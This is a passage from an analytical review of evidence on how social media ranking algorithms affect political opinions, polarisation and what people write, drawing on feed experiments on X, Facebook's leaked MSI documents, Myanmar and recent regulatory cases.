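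In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms. They can ask a platform directly for data that is public. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests and that their research concerns risks to people in the EU. If they qualify, the regulator requires the platform to provide the data. The detailed rules for internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the company had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

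Researchers could use records obtained under Article 40 to see when a platform changed its ranking and what people saw before and after. That would make disputes like the one over the 63 emergency changes easier to settle, at least for European users. But the law does not require a platform to give half of a researcher's volunteers a different feed. Researchers who want to do that without the company's permission have to alter the feed on the volunteers' own computers.

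## Feed experiments run without the platforms

Researchers can change what people see without a company's help in two ways. One is to pay users to change a setting the platform already offers, such as X's choice between the ranked "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. This is cheap and tests the platform's actual ranking, but researchers can compare only the options the company provides.

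The other way is to ask people to install a browser extension, a small program that alters web pages on their own computers. Earlier studies used extensions to record feeds. An extension that reranks a feed works as follows:

1. The user opens her feed, and the platform sends her browser a batch of posts.
2. Before the browser displays them, the extension sends their text to the researchers' server.
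3. A model on the server scores the posts. The server then reorders them and, in some experiments, removes some or adds others.
4. The extension displays the new list and records what the user does.

The detour slows the page, so researchers delay the control group's feed by the same amount. Otherwise they might mistake the effects of a slow website for the effects of a new ranking. The extension can only rearrange posts the platform has picked, unless the researchers supply others. It also does not work inside phone apps.

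### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used the first method in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid active American users of X $2.50 to stay on one feed for about seven weeks and then return for a second survey. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second. About 85% said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time.

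Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, so some people in each group had to switch. This amounted to two experiments, one on turning ranking on and one on turning it off.

| Answers after seven weeks | Stayed chronological (626 people) | Switched ranking on (580) | Stayed ranked (1,918) | Switched ranking off (1,841) |
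|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that matter to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching ranking on moved all three answers in a conservative direction, by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points. Switching it off moved each answer by at most about one point, and none of those changes was statistically significant. The researchers' combined index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction when people switched ranking on (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) and 0.02 when they switched it off.

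Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or on which party people identified with. The change in opinions seemed to occur among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

### Accounts that stay followed

Gauthier and colleagues paid some participants to run an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, to find out what the ranking promoted. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The share of posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and the share by news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.

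People who switched ranking on also began to follow more conservative activists, but not more liberal ones. The researchers think this explains why switching ranking off had so little effect. Suppose a user follows 50 accounts that each post once a day. The ranked feed shows her posts from five activists who each post ten times a day, and she follows them. If she returns to the chronological feed, half the posts she sees will be from those activists.

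The extension data fit this explanation. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched ranking on than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The explanation might also account for why the 2020 Facebook experiments, which removed ranking for people who had used it for years, found no political effects.

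But the experiment does not show that the new accounts kept opinions in place. No participant went from the chronological feed to the ranked one and back, so the researchers could not see whether new follows or new opinions lasted. People may also have followed conservative activists because their opinions had already changed. The researchers could have tested the explanation by moving the 580 people back to the chronological feed and surveying them a third time. If it is right, their opinions should have stayed the same, especially among those who had followed new accounts.

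### How firm the asymmetry is

The effect of switching ranking on was estimated from 1,206 people. A difference of 5.5 points in a group of 580 is about 32 people. The p-values for policy priorities and the Trump investigations are 0.023 and 0.022, so if ranking had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 45 for each question. In a survey with many questions, one or two such results would not be surprising. The combined index is better evidence because it tests all the questions together, and its p-value is 0.004.

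It would also be a mistake to infer an asymmetry just because one effect is statistically significant and the other is not. Two effects can fall on either side of that line while being nearly the same size. If switching ranking on and off had equal and opposite effects, the two would add up to zero. A rough calculation from the published figures gives the following:

- **Combined index:** the two effects add up to 0.14 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.05. Chance would rarely produce a sum that far from zero.
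- **Trump investigations:** the two effects add up to about 4.5 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Equal and opposite effects could easily produce this.

The asymmetry is therefore well supported for opinions taken together, but not for every question separately.

The cause of the asymmetry is less certain, because the people who could switch ranking on had earlier chosen not to use it. They were slightly older than the other participants, more often white and university-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Reweighting the sample to remove these differences did not change the results. But people who change a default may also want more control over what they read, and Gauthier and colleagues accept that such unmeasured traits could contribute to it.

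Many of these 1,206 people had presumably used the ranked feed before they turned it off. This is a problem for the proposed explanation, because any activists they followed then should still have been in their feeds when the experiment began. They may have unfollowed those accounts, or used the ranked feed when it promoted different accounts.

Randomly assigning new users to a feed when they join would avoid both problems. Twitter did this for years with the 1% of accounts it kept on a chronological timeline, but the study by Huszár and colleagues measured what those users saw, not their opinions.

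### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching ranking off changes many things about a feed at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign that instead changed how much people saw of one kind of post.

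A language model scored each political post from 0 to 8, giving one point for each of eight attitudes the post expressed. These included hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and partisan bias about facts. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it scored at least four. Such posts made up about a third of the political posts participants saw and a tenth of all posts.

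For the first three days, the extension left every feed unchanged. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that matched the participant's politics. The first experiment had 727 participants and the second had 529, and each had its own control group.

In the preprint, participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree feeling thermometer (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), covers the same number of participants. A summary by Northeastern University gives average changes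 of 2 degrees in each direction.

Participants also answered short questions inside the feed as they used it. Seeing fewer hostile posts lowered anger by about five points out of 100, and seeing more raised it by about the same amount. In the survey afterwards, the researchers found no significant difference in emotions. That survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

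The researchers found no measurable effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than milder political posts, though political posts in general got more than other posts. X could apparently have shown these users fewer hostile posts with little loss of engagement, although a larger experiment might have detected a small loss.

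The two changes had similar effects but differed greatly in size. Before the intervention, participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Moving hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91%, or roughly 15 posts a day, while adding them raised exposure by 23%, or roughly four. The point estimates suggest that adding a hostile post did several times as much harm as moving one down did good, but the experiment cannot establish this because both confidence intervals run from almost nothing to more than four degrees.

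This experiment has an advantage over the X one because participants did not know which change they were getting. About three-quarters noticed no effect on their feeds, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. People who switch a setting themselves know they have done so, which might influence their survey answers.

A platform that adopted the method would have to decide which opinions count as hostile. Some posts that oppose cooperation between parties make a serious argument against a bad compromise. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship had kept them from removing any posts. However, few readers will see a post that the software moves far enough down the feed.

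### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether software could also reduce hostility by promoting better posts. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two methods of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, they used a browser extension to apply the five methods to Facebook, X and Reddit. About 2,700 of the 9,386 American participants formed a control group, and the rest each got one of the five rankings.

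The table shows the change in an index of affective polarisation, which combined the feeling thermometer with questions about being friends with supporters of each party. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 |
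| Bridging, less toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied expectations, such as a conservative supporting a Democrat | −0.020 |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 |
| Added news | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* |
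| All five combined | | −0.027* |

All five estimates point towards less polarisation, but they are too imprecise to show which ranking worked best. The combined result has a p-value of about 0.02, calculated from its standard error. This is moderate evidence, because polarisation was one of ten main outcomes the researchers registered in advance.

On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40, but this was significant only at the 10% level. About half of the reduction in polarisation seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would consider an improvement. The researchers found no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news, and even the people who got added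 news did not know more of it.

Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Average use of each site was a few minutes a day, so these are changes of roughly 7 to 11%. Stray and colleagues conclude that a ranking can be better for society without hurting business.

The headline figure makes the increase in time on X look more certain than it is. The combined figures for time are almost identical to the preprint's figures for the two bridging rankings alone. The separate estimates for X range from 0.48 minutes more with the "bridging, less toxic" ranking to 0.51 minutes less with "diverse approval", and the simple average across the five rankings is only 0.13 minutes more. Some of the discrepancy may arise because the rankings started on different dates, but the preprint may also contain an error.

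Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The index combines good experiences, such as learning something useful, with bad ones, such as seeing content that seemed harmful to the world, so a lower score could mean fewer good experiences, more bad ones or both. The fall came mostly from "added news" and "challenging stereotypes", which both inserted posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. The "bridging, less toxic" ranking reduced polarisation about as much as "added news" did, without a significant fall in the index, so reducing hostility does not necessarily make a feed less pleasant.

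### Subscriptions and a simulated video site

People can also change their own feeds by following different sources. In a field experiment published in 2021, the economist Ro'ee Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side. According to Stray and colleagues, this narrowed the thermometer gap by 0.96 degrees, or about 0.03 standard deviations. Levy's experiment differs from the Facebook experiment that reduced like-minded posts, because users agreed to add particular news outlets and the ranking stayed the same.

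Piccardi and colleagues point out that large experiments on contact with the other side have found both decreases and increases in polarisation. One possible reason is that such contact can mean reading an insult or, as for Levy's participants, articles from a news organisation.

Researchers can control recommendations more tightly by building their own version of a platform. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) used this approach for YouTube. The limited effects it found make it less likely that a brief run of one-sided videos turns an ordinary viewer into a partisan, but the experiments did not test months of viewing. Stray and colleagues warn that findings from simulated platforms may not apply to real ones, where people choose when to watch and when to leave.

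### The effects on one scale

These experiments report their results in different units, so the table gives each result as a change, in degrees, in the gap between a person's warmth towards the two parties. A negative number means less polarisation. One standard deviation of that gap was 35 degrees in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and the table uses this figure to convert every result reported in standard deviations. The conversion for the hostile-post experiment assumes that people's feelings about their own party did not change.

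| Experiment | Change in the gap (degrees) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed on Facebook, 2020 | within 1 of zero | within about 2 of zero |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | −1.1 | −2.2 to 0.0 |
| Switching X's ranking on, 2023 (Gauthier and colleagues) | −0.1 | about −1.4 to 1.1 |
| Fewer hostile posts on X, 2024 (Piccardi and colleagues) | −2.1 | −4.1 to −0.2 |
| More hostile posts on X, 2024 (Piccardi and colleagues) | +2.5 | 0.2 to 4.8 |
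| Five new rankings, 2024–25 (Stray and colleagues) | −1.5 | −3.0 to 0.1 |
| Subscribing to the other side's news (Levy) | −1.0 | – |

The conversions are rough, especially for the 2023 X experiment, whose index also included party identification. Even so, the results conflict less than headlines about "no effect" and "reduced polarisation" suggest, because an effect of about one degree in the expected direction would fall inside or very close to every interval in the table.

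Researchers often compare such effects with the long-term growth of the gap, which is about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States. An effect of 1.5 degrees is equivalent to two and a half years of that growth, but it is less than 4% of a 40-degree gap. Stray and colleagues cite a review of other attempts to reduce polarisation, mostly single sessions, which found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees. The reviewers doubted that those effects lasted or that anyone could produce them on a large scale. A platform, by contrast, could apply a new ranking to all its users and leave it in place.

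Milli and colleagues found that X's ranking promotes hostility. If hostile posts make people colder towards the other party, switching that ranking off should reduce polarisation. The 2023 experiment found no such reduction, but it might have been too small to detect one. Removing 91% of hostile posts made people 2.1 degrees warmer. If switching to the chronological feed removes a fifth of them and the effect is proportional, people would become about half a degree warmer, which the 2023 experiment could not reliably distinguish from zero.

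The difference between Facebook and X may also matter. Political content made up about 7% of what the median American Facebook user saw in 2020, whereas about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political. Reordering posts therefore affects much more of the political content people read on X. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the estimated reduction in polarisation was also smaller, and no longer significant, among people who had not used X before the rankings changed. That comparison is imprecise, but it is consistent with a larger effect on X.

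Opinions and feelings can also change separately. Turning on X's ranking algorithm shifted opinions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, more than four times as much as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed polarisation. Someone may have no firm view of a new criminal investigation and form one from her feed, but she has probably disliked the other party for years. A study that measured only affective polarisation would have missed the main political effect of X's ranking in 2023.

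### Desktop volunteers in an American election

Browser extensions reach only part of what people see. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants used the three sites for an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the computers with the extension, but half of them said they spent more than an hour and a half a day on social media. The researchers therefore changed only a small part of most people's feeds. They expect a larger effect from changing the phone apps too, which is plausible but untested. To address this problem, Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to use X only in the browser, but this changed how some of them used it.

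The participants were also unusual. Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to get their final sample. They excluded people who did little of their social media use on a computer and people unwilling to let researchers read their feeds, who may be more suspicious of institutions in general. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned that way. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, so their result probably overstates the effect on someone who uses X to follow football.

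Many people also dropped out. About 17,000 installed the extension for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and completed at least one survey. About half of those answered a survey after the rankings had changed, and 3,739 people answered the last one. Dropout was similar in the treatment and control groups, which makes a biased comparison less likely. But if the people who most disliked their new feeds dropped out, the experiment would understate how unpleasant a ranking was, even if just as many people left the control group for other reasons.

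Both extension experiments took place around the 2024 presidential election. A campaign fills feeds with hostile posts, so removing them may have a larger effect than it would at other times. Campaigns also fill television and conversation with politics, which could hide the effect of a feed. The 2023 experiment avoided the election but covered only one country with two dominant parties and one company's ranking, which has since changed. X could also have changed its ranking during the experiment without telling anyone. The comparison between the groups would still be fair, but the researchers would not know exactly which ranking they had tested.

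## Company documents and case reports

The feed experiments left almost all non-participants' feeds unchanged, so they could not show whether ranking affects what people write. Most of the evidence on that question comes from companies' internal documents and from particular episodes. The fullest record concerns a change Facebook made to its News Feed in 2018. Frances Haugen, a product manager there, copied thousands of pages of internal research and leaked them to *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. Other news organisations later obtained redacted copies that her lawyers had given to Congress.

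### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts by how much "meaningful social interaction" (MSI) they were likely to produce. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed at the time, explained that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. Publishers and businesses would lose reach, but those whose posts started conversations between friends would lose less, so publishers could learn from the announcement how to limit their losses. Facebook also promised to keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting.

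Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Internal memos contain a second reason. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible, and an employee in a training video cited both, mentioning an "ethical duty" to users and saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

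*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article by Metz, describes how Facebook decided how much each kind of interaction should count. The company had little more than a month to do so. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and found that they cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. It also studied experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after each kind of feedback. So Facebook chose the weights partly for their effect on the number of posts users would write, not on the tone of those posts.

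| Interaction | Points in the first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was "significant" if it contained at least five different words or similar units of text. Hagey and Horwitz report different points for replies to invitations but agree on the rest. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number that depended on how close the people involved were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

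Suppose a holiday photograph gets 60 likes and two significant comments, which earn 60 + 60 = 120 points. A provocative article gets ten likes, ten angry reactions and 12 significant comments, which earn 10 + 50 + 360 = 420. If everyone arguing is a stranger, the article's total falls to 126, about the same as the photograph's. If they are friends, whose interactions count in full, it stays at 420. The closeness multiplier reduced the reward for quarrels between strangers, but the formula could not distinguish a quarrel between friends from a pleasant conversation.

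### What Facebook's staff reported

The change did much of what the company wanted, slowing the fall in comments and mostly increasing the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 internal note that credits MSI with more time spent looking at the News Feed. The two news accounts may be describing different measures or periods. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had fallen.

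That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. One, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals did badly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

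A Facebook researcher examined the complaint in a memo of November 2018. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher warned that some publishers would take advantage of this. But as Metz describes it, the analysis shows only a correlation. The comments may not have caused the clicks, since a shocking story may attract both clicks and angry comments.

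Two researchers collected similar complaints from political parties in an internal report of April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. The researchers heard much the same from parties in Taiwan and India.

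This is the most direct evidence that ranking changed what people wrote, because the writers themselves said so and gave the reason. But a party that has decided to attack its rivals may prefer to blame Facebook, and nobody seems to have checked the Polish estimate by counting the party's posts. Counting its Facebook posts and leaflets from before and after January 2018 would have helped to separate the effect of the feed from a general change in strategy.

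Ranking may also have discouraged the personal posts that Facebook wanted more of. In a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", an employee argued that accepting a friend request has almost no downside when ranking is good, because the system hides posts by people with whom the user has little in common. On this argument, people collect friends they hardly know and become less willing to share personal news. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that the same employee wrote that people used Facebook less as soon as the company switched ranking off, and that colleagues disputed the presentation in the comments. If the employee's argument is right, MSI was partly an attempt to use ranking to reverse a decline in personal posts that ranking had helped to cause.

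### Changes proposed and made

Facebook's researchers concentrated on reshares and found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among them. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Others wanted to remove "downstream MSI", the part of the formula that raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

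Early tests suggested that removing downstream MSI reduced false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook removed it for posts about health and civic affairs. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to go further. In her memo about the meeting, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political content.

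The angry reaction counted the same as other emojis until at least December 2019. Facebook later cut it to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 staff announced that it would soon count for nothing. This change attracted a lot of attention, but it removes only 50 of the provocative article's 420 points in the example above, because most of the points come from comments. The same round of changes excluded deleted comments and single-character comments, so a long insult would still count unless it was deleted.

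An engineering post by Facebook (2021) says that the company weighted predicted actions according to what people called meaningful in surveys, but the proposal for the angry reaction also records a discussion with the communications department about whether giving it zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public. An employee wrote in a leaked internal memo, Facebook's *Political Influences on Content Policy*, that the communications and public policy teams gave input on the design of algorithms and often blocked changes that might harm powerful politicians. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, report that Facebook has denied withholding changes to the News Feed because of their effect on any one party, and they present documents that they believe contradict this denial.

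### What the documents can establish

The leaked documents show that employees warned about the 2018 change, that publishers and political parties complained about it, and that Facebook adopted some fixes and limited others. Employees wrote these first-hand accounts for colleagues and had no obvious reason to make the company look bad. The documents are much weaker evidence of how large the effects were.

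The headline of Hagey and Horwitz's article says that Facebook "got angrier", but the article does not measure anger across the platform before and after the change. Its closest evidence is a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. That period began before Facebook changed its ranking, and the constitutional crisis alone could easily have made people ruder.

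Zuckerberg's motive is also less clear than the article implies. It reports that he did not want fixes that reduced engagement, whereas Stepanov's memo refers to MSI. Facebook used MSI both as a sign that its business was healthy and as its measure of whether people were having worthwhile interactions. He may have been unwilling to reduce MSI because he wanted to protect revenue, or because he believed it measured what was good for users, although by then his own researchers had given him good reasons to doubt that it did.

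An outside study of local American parties has a similar gap. Shares of Republican parties' posts doubled relative to shares of Democratic parties' posts in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* quotes the researchers as saying only that Facebook's ranking "possibly" explains this, since they could not see the algorithm. The shift also came in late 2018, most of a year after MSI began.

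Facebook's main public reply was that journalists had selected quotations to suit their story. Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) that researchers propose many ideas and that some would do more harm than good. A company that studies its own problems will produce more embarrassing documents than one that does not. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares to rank posts, and that the company had run three tests before launch. Facebook also argued, as quoted by Fortune (2021), that the evidence did not make social media the *primary* cause of polarisation. The studies of age groups and countries support that, but MSI could still have rewarded divisive posts, as critics complained.

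Clegg is right that the documents are a selection. Haugen chose what to copy, and journalists chose what to quote. Readers can now partly check the journalists' choices. Harvard researchers built a searchable collection called FBarchive, which *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) used to review the methods and findings of 19 internal studies of young users. Gizmodo has published documents in batches but left out two of the notes explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information. Only Meta could show what Haugen did not copy, such as any experiment in which MSI made political posts milder.

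### Whether rewards change what people write

Research outside the company supports parts of the mechanism. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*, William Brady and colleagues (2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. When a user's outraged tweets got more likes and shares than usual, that user tended to express more outrage afterwards. News events could produce the same pattern by making a user and her audience angry for several days, so the researchers also ran experiments on a simulated social network where they controlled the feedback. Participants learned to post more outrage when it earned them more likes.

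The rewards in that study came from other users, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking. But when a system shows outraged posts to more people, those posts can collect more likes. Rewards had a weaker effect on users in politically extreme networks, who already expressed a lot of outrage. Feedback may therefore change moderate users more than committed partisans.

Publishers can learn faster than individuals because they test their headlines. In *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption*, Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed about 105,000 versions of headlines that the website Upworthy had shown to randomly chosen readers. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms. The average click rate was about 1.5%, so one more negative word would gain roughly one click for every 3,000 times the headline was shown.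 This is trivial for a single story, but an editor who always keeps the winning headline will gradually publish more negative ones without deciding to. Upworthy ran these tests before 2018, so the incentive predates MSI.

Politicians do not always follow such incentives. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, studied more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates for Congress in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and the January 6th attack on the Capitol got far more engagement than tweets about the economy, health care or education, but candidates wrote mostly about the latter, which voters said mattered more to them. Candidates who gained the most from divisive subjects were no more likely than others to raise them, even if they were challengers who badly needed attention.

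Part of the reason seems to be that the gains shrink with repetition. A candidate who tweets about guns every day gets less from each tweet than one who does so occasionally. But divisive subjects still outperformed the others when candidates used them heavily, so Ramaswamy and Bailey suggest that candidates also hold back to seem in agreement with their voters.

Ramaswamy and Bailey's finding is the best evidence against a strong version of the claim that engagement determines what politicians say. It does not contradict what the Polish party told Facebook, because they measured which topics politicians discussed and the party was describing tone. For example, a candidate can write about health care every day and insult her opponent's plan in every tweet.

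### Selection without persuasion

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, gives a general account of these effects. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of messages available to everybody gradually changes. Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment". On this view, a feed could seriously damage public information even if an experiment found that it changed none of its readers' opinions within three months.

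Discussing the 2020 Facebook experiments, the political scientist Kevin Munger argued that social media's largest effect by far is the effect of audience feedback on producers, and that looking for changes in individual users is a habit left over from the study of broadcasting.

Selection can change the mix of pages even if no author learns anything. Suppose there are 50 calm political pages and 50 angry ones, and none changes its style. The calm ones get less attention, so a fifth of them give up each year, compared with a tenth of the angry ones. After five years about 16 calm pages and 30 angry ones are left, and the angry share has risen from 50% to 64%. A study that tracked the anger of individual authors would find no change.

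Researchers have measured some steps of this argument much better than others. The comparisons of ranked and chronological feeds on Twitter and X leave little doubt that ranking rewards some messages more than others, and Brady's experiments show that people can learn from such rewards. No one has yet measured the last step, in which ranking changes the whole supply of posts. Measuring it would require comparing platforms, countries or communities that got a new ranking at different times. Facebook may have come close to creating such a comparison by accident, because by September 2018 it was using a different balance of MSI and video in 11 countries. It chose those countries partly because MSI was working badly in them, so they would not be a fair control group, but a study of how their publishers' posts changed would still be useful.

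X has tried to change the supply of posts directly. It pays popular accounts a share of advertising revenue, and in November 2025 it began to display the country where each account was based. Some accounts that posed as patriotic Americans and posted racist material turned out to operate from Africa and Asia. Soave (2026), in *Elon Musk Should Let Nikita Bier Fix Revenue Sharing on X*, quotes a March 2026 announcement that X would give more weight to views from an account's home region "to better reward the content we want on X". Soave describes this as a change to the ranking, but the announcement concerns payments. The payment scheme is a useful case for the supply argument because money gives people a reason to post things they may not believe. X did not say how it would judge whether the change had worked.

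### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against a ranked feed concerns Myanmar. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. People had been spreading hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook for years beforehand.

The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument" for people spreading hate in a country where most users regarded it as the internet. It called the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission mainly described how people had used the platform and how Facebook had failed to stop them. It asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence, which suggests it did not consider that question settled.

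Facebook commissioned an assessment of its role in Myanmar from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which published it in November 2018. Facebook accepted the conclusion that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. The remedies mostly concerned moderation, such as stricter enforcement of its rules and more staff who understood the country.

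Amnesty International went much further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), arguing that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that this followed from a business that depends on engagement. It also described a severe failure of moderation, since in 2014 the company had only one moderator who spoke Burmese. Amnesty drew heavily on the leaked documents for its claim about algorithms. These included an internal finding from 2016 that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism, but that research was about political groups in Germany.

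The 2018 ranking change came too late to have caused the attacks of 2017. But Mosseri confirmed in his announcement that Facebook was already ranking posts by reactions, comments and shares, so an earlier form of engagement ranking could have contributed. It is hard to say how much, because the army and nationalist monks were deliberately spreading propaganda through Facebook and other channels, and no part of the country had an unranked feed for comparison. Moderation and ranking are also not fully separate causes, since ranking cannot spread a post any further once a moderator removes it.

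Some of Facebook's later actions suggest that its staff thought ranking mattered in Myanmar. By April 2020 the company was reducing the influence of predicted reshares in Myanmar and Ethiopia. According to a note from December 2019, people in Myanmar took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult. At the time, the ranking formula gave a "haha" five points, the same as a heart.

### Courts and regulators

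Haugen's lawyers also used the documents in eight complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, each accusing Facebook of misleading investors, according to Just Security. In one about the 2018 change, Gizmodo reports, they argued that Zuckerberg had presented MSI as a move away from engagement, while internal research found that it made misinformation and hate speech worse. These are one side's accusations, and the regulator could decide whether Facebook misled investors without establishing how much harm the ranking did.

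More recent cases have the same limitation. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram an easy way to choose a feed that does not rely on profiling, and to stop switching them back to the default. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, had brought the case shortly before a national election. The court based the order on users' right to choose under the Digital Services Act, so it did not have to decide whether the ranked feed affected anyone's politics.

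In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the same law. It cited endless scrolling, automatic video playback, notifications and the personalised recommender, and said that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of compulsive use. A month later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said that she had become addicted to their apps as a child. In both cases, the recommender was only one of several features at issue. An app could remove endless scrolling and automatic playback and still reward users with more attention when their posts start quarrels.
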